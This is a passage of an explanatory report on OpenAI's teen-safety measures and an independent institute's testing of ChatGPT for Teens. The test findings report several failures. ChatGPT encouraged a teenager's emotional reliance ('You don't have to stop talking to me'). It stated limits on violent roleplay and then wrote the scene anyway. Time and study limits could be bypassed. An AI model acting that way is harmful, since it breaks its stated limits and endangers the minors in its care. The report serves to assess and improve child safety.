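Asked in June what she hoped to see within a year, Cerioli said that products, safety and parental controls were all improving. She said child safety had felt like a lonely subject two or three years earlier but was now on the G7's agenda. She hoped parents would come to trust AI products, though she doubted a year would be enough. She also wanted companies to work faster.

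Cerioli had been similarly hopeful on the podcast, which OpenAI did not run, saying that companies increasingly wanted to work with researchers. Her hopefulness on the panel was therefore probably more than politeness towards her host. She did not single out OpenAI for praise there, and she was speaking two months before it launched ChatGPT for Teens, so her remarks were not a judgement of that product or of how it later performed in independent tests.

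She returned to the OpenAI Forum, the company's events programme, on 5 October 2026 for a discussion in Washington that Lehane moderated. The other panellists were Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, Chuck Melley of CodeAI and Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive. OpenAI lists the one-hour recording as "Responsible AI for Teens". Langreo (2026) reports in *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* that the panellists proposed ways to give companies incentives to build responsible products. Cerioli had written in her March report that incentives "remain misaligned" as long as companies measure success mainly by engagement and retention.

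## How OpenAI's protections for teenagers work and how they have tested

To protect teenagers, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, age prediction in January 2026 and ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. None of them reaches every teenager. Parents receive alerts only after linking to a teenager's account, and the automatic protections apply only if OpenAI knows or suspects that the user is under 18.

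### Parental controls

A parent and a teenager link their accounts when one sends an invitation and the other accepts it. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent at a time. Either can end the link whenever they like. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Introducing parental controls* (29 September 2025), that it would notify the parent if the teenager ended the link. The controls therefore depend on the teenager's consent and offer little to a family whose child hides their use of ChatGPT or opens a second account.

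After linking, the parent can change settings that the teenager cannot override. The main ones, with the defaults from OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page, are these:

| Setting | Effect when on | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Limits graphic content, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals | On |
| Saved memories | Lets ChatGPT draw on what it has stored about the teenager | On |
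| Voice mode | Allows spoken conversations | On |
| Image generation | Lets the teenager create and edit images | On |
| Model training | Lets OpenAI use the conversations to improve its models | Off |
| Study mode | Starts new conversations with guided tutoring | Off |
| Quiet hours | Blocks ChatGPT during a set period | Off |

A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing else gets the content filter and the alerts, but no time limits. It is somewhat unclear whether OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' chats by default. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, states that it does unless teenagers or their parents opt out.

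Parents cannot read the conversations. OpenAI's systems flag prompts that suggest a serious risk of self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers examines them. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification, sharing only what the parent needs to know to help. OpenAI accepted from the start that it would raise some false alarms, which it thought better than staying silent. Human review should reduce these, but it takes time. OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute.

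OpenAI has since widened the alerts. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI would also alert parents if a teenager with a linked account broke its rules on violence. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders on 10 September.

### Age prediction

Parental controls don't protect teenagers whose parents never link an account, and anyone can enter a false birth date. OpenAI therefore proposed estimating users' ages. In *Building towards age prediction*, published on 16 September 2025, it promised to treat users as under 18 whenever it was unsure, and to give adults a way to prove their age.

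The system reached ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and was due in the European Union some weeks later. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four kinds of signal: how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how their use changes over time, and the age they gave. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. None of these signals is decisive, since a maths teacher may ask about algebra homework every afternoon. The prediction can change, so an account may later move from the adult version to the teen version.

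An adult whose account moves in this way receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can do this in the account settings through Persona, an outside company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI does not receive the images, and Persona deletes them within seven days. After verification, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age.

During the rollout, the TechRadar article *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been placed in the teen version and thought that verification invaded their privacy. Complaints like these reveal only cases where adults are mistaken for teenagers, because a 15-year-old who is given an adult account has good reason not to report the error.

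### The reported error rate

The best-known figure for the opposite mistake, classing minors as adults, comes from the Wall Street Journal. According to The Decoder's summary of its report, the system at times made this mistake with about 12 per cent of minors, and about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, OpenAI would have treated about 12 million minors a week as adults. This mattered particularly for adult mode, which those minors could have reached.

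The calculation assumes that the 12 per cent applies to all under-18 users, which may be wrong because teenagers who give their real age at sign-up go straight into the teen version. If OpenAI measured the error only among accounts whose age it had to guess, the true number would be smaller. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although the reported rate occurred only "at times", and the figure predates ChatGPT for Teens. Twelve million is therefore a rough indication of the problem's scale in early 2026, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. The company told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI's posts on age prediction give no error rate.

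OpenAI could miss fewer minors by requiring less evidence before it treats someone as under 18. Age-prediction systems typically score how likely each user is to be a minor, and the company chooses a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off identifies more minors but also misclassifies more adults as minors.

ChatGPT has many more adult users than minors, so small changes in the error rate for adults affect a lot of people. It had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, which would mean at least 900 million adults if the estimate of 100 million minors still held. If a lower cut-off halved the error rate for minors from 12 to 6 per cent, it would protect 6 million more of them. If it also misclassified one more adult in every hundred, 9 million more adults would lose access to features or have to verify their age. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented for illustration, and the real one could be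 higher or lower. Only more informative signals or a better model can reduce both errors at once.

Many people would accept some adults being treated as minors, since an adult can correct the mistake with a selfie, while a child treated as an adult may come to harm. OpenAI's promise to choose the safer version when it is unsure of a user's age implies the same judgement. But what counts as "unsure" depends on a cut-off that the company has not disclosed.

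### ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens runs in the ordinary ChatGPT app and turns on automatically. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that the global rollout began on 18 August on free and paid personal plans, with full availability in Australia expected on 8 September.

Much of what was new in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) concerned schoolwork. The company announced reminders that direct teenagers to Study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut. Study mode guides them through a problem with questions and hints. Parents or teenagers can also set Study Hours, when Study mode is on by default. Other additions include a warning before a teenager uploads a sensitive image. *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026), a CNN report published by ABC11,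 describes prompts to take a break after 90 minutes of activity within three hours.

OpenAI also tightened the under-18 section of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. With teenagers, ChatGPT should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, suggest that it is conscious or has feelings, or present itself as a friend unprompted. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when the content is not graphic.

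Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said the company had identified cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. This resembles Cerioli's standard of judging how a chatbot behaves as well as what it tells a child, but it does not show that she or the council shaped the rules. OpenAI credits people who later joined the council with advice on only one of its protections for teenagers, the parental controls, including the alerts. For age prediction, it names the American Psychological Association, the online safety group ConnectSafely and the Global Physician Network. In the August announcement, it refers only to unnamed experts. The public evidence therefore does not connect the council with age prediction or ChatGPT for Teens.

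Child safety experts were wary of the launch and told Engadget that OpenAI first had to prove it could be trusted, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Meetali Jain, the executive director of Tech Justice Law, wanted OpenAI to explain how it would put the safeguards into practice and to commit to independent testing. She argued that nobody could hold companies to their word while they policed themselves, according to So (2026) in *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*. Jain's organisation represents families who are suing AI companies, so she is not neutral, but OpenAI could have met her demand without admitting fault.

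Brendan Bouffard of the children's advocacy group Fairplay made a narrower objection, that ChatGPT's long-term memory stayed on in the teen version unless a parent restricted it. He called this "a major gap in safety". OpenAI's own list of default settings confirms that memory was on. This default matters more than most because teenagers whose parents never link an account may have the least supervision.

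Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky of the Youth AI Safety Institute welcomed the idea of a separate experience for minors but asked for evidence that it worked. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, they asked how many families had linked accounts, how quickly alerts arrived, and how well OpenAI detected teenagers who had logged out or given a false age. They also noticed a tension between OpenAI telling the model not to imply that it had feelings and letting teenagers make its style warmer and more enthusiastic.

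### The Common Sense Media assessment

On 7 October 2026, the Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It had tested ChatGPT on teen accounts from 13 July to 17 August, then repeated the tests after the launch, from 25 August to 28 September. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half in each period.

This before-and-after design is useful but, as the Institute acknowledges, cannot isolate the effect of ChatGPT for Teens, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model in between. The Institute also did not measure how closely its raters agreed, and it tested only in the San Francisco Bay Area, without voice mode or image generation. Adults wrote the messages, and teenagers may describe a crisis less openly.

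OpenAI and other technology companies help fund Common Sense Media, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that it takes money from makers of products it evaluates and says that it keeps full editorial independence. OpenAI's money would be a reason for leniency, so it hardly explains this rating. Money from competitors could encourage a harsher one, though nothing suggests that it did.

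**Alerts.** Testers opened more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent, and posed as teenagers in crisis. They talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. In the Institute's longer tests, which ran for weeks, four alerts arrived. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour. None of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation.

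The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. OpenAI disputes the test. It told the Institute that accounts must have been linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it added this to its help pages only afterwards. The Institute then checked its accounts and found that some had been linked that long and others had not, but it does not give the numbers. Fowler (2026), who works at the Institute, writes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that alerts also failed on accounts that had been linked for much longer.

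OpenAI's objection weakens the result but doesn't refute it, because the accounts that had been linked long enough should still have produced alerts. The Institute's explanation for the failure is less certain than the failure itself. Testers had used the accounts that did trigger alerts for weeks, but those were also paid accounts. A better test would send the same message from old and new accounts of the same type, all linked for at least a day. The delay was itself a problem for parents, who had no way of knowing about it.

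**Crisis referrals.** Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the Institute's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. On the accounts of supposed 13-year-olds, ChatGPT responded to those 201 as follows:

| What the response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
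| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT thus missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, but it had missed almost as many before. The drop in hotline referrals is more worrying. Their share fell from 63 to 3 per cent on depression prompts and from 88 to 77 per cent on suicide and self-harm prompts, though it rose from 4 to 58 per cent on substance use prompts. ChatGPT also nearly stopped asking questions that clinicians use to judge urgency, such as whether the teenager felt faint.

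OpenAI replied that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period, as Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids*. Both findings could be true, because real conversations cover a different mix of subjects from the Institute's prompts. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim unless it publishes the data.

**Age prediction.** Testers also posed as younger teenagers on several accounts with a stated age of 19. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, middle school homework and getting lifts from their parents, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers, but none of the accounts moved into the teen version.

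OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals, can take up to two weeks to decide, and applies some weaker protections in the meantime. The caution is understandable, since a single remark could be a joke or come from a parent typing for a child. The accounts might also have switched after the seven-day test ended. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old in distress, and the Institute saw no sign of the interim protections. The wait also seems to conflict with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer version when unsure.

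**Friend-like talk.** The Institute tested accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old with 168 prompts about friendship, identity and similar subjects. The answers after the launch were mostly equivalent to the earlier ones, and some were almost identical. ChatGPT named deep blue as its probable favourite colour. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It rarely suggested speaking to an adult about such worries, but reliably did so when the risk came from another person.

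A favourite colour is harmless by itself. The reply about friends is harder to defend because it encourages the habit the friends had questioned, and OpenAI's new rules were supposed to prevent emotional dependence. OpenAI's argument about the linking delay does not apply to this result.

**Schoolwork and time limits.** A "Show me the answer" button let teenagers skip the tutoring in Study mode, and they could leave Study Hours by deleting a short prefix from their message. OpenAI told Axios that this way out of Study Hours was intentional, because education experts and teenagers had advised it to keep the feature flexible. That choice is defensible if parents understand it. Homework reminders appeared in 91 per cent of tests with Study mode off, but ChatGPT then completed all 80 assignments, whereas before the launch it had completed about 80 per cent.

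Quiet Hours worked unless the teenager changed the device's time zone. Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in very long chats. Testers who spent three hours moving between chats saw none, although by CNN's description they should have.

ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay, and it generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Clinical reviewers judged many of its crisis responses sound. On the 13-year-old's account, it refused to set a minimum calorie intake, recognised physical danger signs after purging, and repeatedly urged the teenager to tell her mother and see a doctor. It refused violent roleplay less reliably, sometimes stating a limit and then writing the scene anyway.

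Torney told Futurism that the new version was not "acting that differently" from the old one (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). That is fair about the chatbot's friend-like talk, but it understates how much better the new version was at advising users to involve adults and how much less often it referred them to hotlines.

The Institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. A ban that relied on stated ages could backfire, because teenagers who lied to get in would receive the adult version and lose the protections that do work. The Institute therefore asks OpenAI to treat all users as minors until they verify that they are adults. This would largely stop minors from being mistaken for adults, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to show their face or an ID to keep using ChatGPT.
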